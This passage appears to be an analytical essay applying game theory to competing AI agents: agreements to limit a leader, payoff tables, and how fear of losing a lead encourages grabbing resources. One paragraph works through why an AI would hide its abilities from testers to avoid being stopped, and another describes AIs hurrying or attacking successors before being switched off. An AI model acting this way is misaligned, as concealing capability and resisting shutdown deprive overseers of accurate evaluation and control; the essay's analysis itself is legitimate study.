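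Agents might agree on limits before any of them gets far ahead, instead of relying on each new leader to punish the last one. In a society of equally capable AIs that share a supply of computing power and learn from each other's ideas, one could get slightly ahead, use its advantage to acquire more, and gradually crowd out the others, even if none of them is greedy or foolish.

This may eventually damage the leader too, because it loses the ideas it was learning from. Even an intelligent leader may not stop, because it may correctly predict that the others will suffer most of the harm, or that its own losses will come too late for it to care. So the others can't count on the leader to restrain itself. But before anyone is ahead, all the agents may want a rule that limits whoever takes the lead.

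Suppose there are ten such agents. If one dominates, the loss of other ideas reduces the society's output from 100 to 60.

| | Leader gets | Each of the others gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 51 | 1 | 60 |
| Rule limiting the leader | 28 | 8 | 100 |

If each agent has a 10% chance of becoming the leader, it can expect 6 without the rule and 10 with it, so all ten should agree to it. But an agent that thinks its chance is 30% can expect 16 without the rule and 14 with it, so it will prefer to go without the rule. An agent's preference changes when it puts its chance at about 23%, so the agents have to make the rule before any of them becomes that confident.

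Dickson and Shepsle find a similar conflict between generations. Before their careers begin, members want everyone to work for as long as possible, and so do members in their last period, who no longer have to work. Members in the middle of their careers may disagree. In a career of eleven periods, a member in the eighth may prefer a rule that lets everyone stop working after seven. If members can vote to change the rule, they may choose one that produces less than the rule they would all have wanted at the start.

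A rule that limits one kind of advantage may push agents toward another. If the society caps computing power, the most capable agent can look for better data or more efficient algorithms, or try to influence whoever writes the rules. It might also persuade the others that nothing is wrong. The rules would have to cover each route to dominance and change as new routes appeared.

Limiting agents according to their capability could also make it harder for everyone to tell who is ahead, because capable agents would have a reason to hide their abilities. In Mohseni's model, even an AI that cared about humans might do this if humans would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable. Suppose an AI gains 10 by continuing to operate and loses 2 by hiding its abilities, and there is a 30% chance that testers will notice. Hiding gives it 0.7 × 10 − 2, or 5, on average, and being honest gives it nothing.

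Even a rule that worked might not protect B. The ten agents agree because each could be the leader, and each needs the others to accept the limits. B has no chance of leading and nothing to offer, so they could leave it out. B's best chance of being included is to join while the others still need something from it. The ten agents also have to enforce the rule while they are still strong enough together to stop the leader.

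### When fear of being overtaken makes things worse

An agent that expects to lose its lead may take what it can while it has the chance. In the earlier zinc example, taxing people for 2 units a year was better than taking 10 at once if δ was at least 0.89. A had a δ of 0.95, so it chose to tax. But suppose A also has a 10% chance each year of losing its lead, after which it can collect nothing. A now values a unit next year at only 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. Taxing is worth 13.8 units in total and taking everything is worth 15.9, so A takes everything.

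Thompson expects AIs to be patient because they can be backed up and have no natural lifespan. But a long life gives an AI reason to be patient only if it expects to keep its position. An AI that could survive for a million years would still have good reason to hurry if it expected a rival to take over its territory next year. It might also attack likely successors, much as declining states sometimes start preventive wars.

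Frequent changes of power can encourage rivals to compromise. *Power Fluctuations and Political Economy* (Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2009) models political parties that take turns in power, and finds that this compromise makes more efficient outcomes sustainable when no party stays in power for long. This contradicts the common belief that a stable ruling group produces better policies.

The parties in this model continue to exist after losing power and can hope to regain it. A party that takes everything today can expect its opponents to do the same when they win power. But A may never regain the lead, and the agent that overtakes it may never need A's cooperation. A higher chance of losing its lead can make A more willing to share if it expects to remain active under a leader that knows how it behaved, but makes it more likely to take B's tenth now if it expects the new leader to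 ignore it or switch it off.
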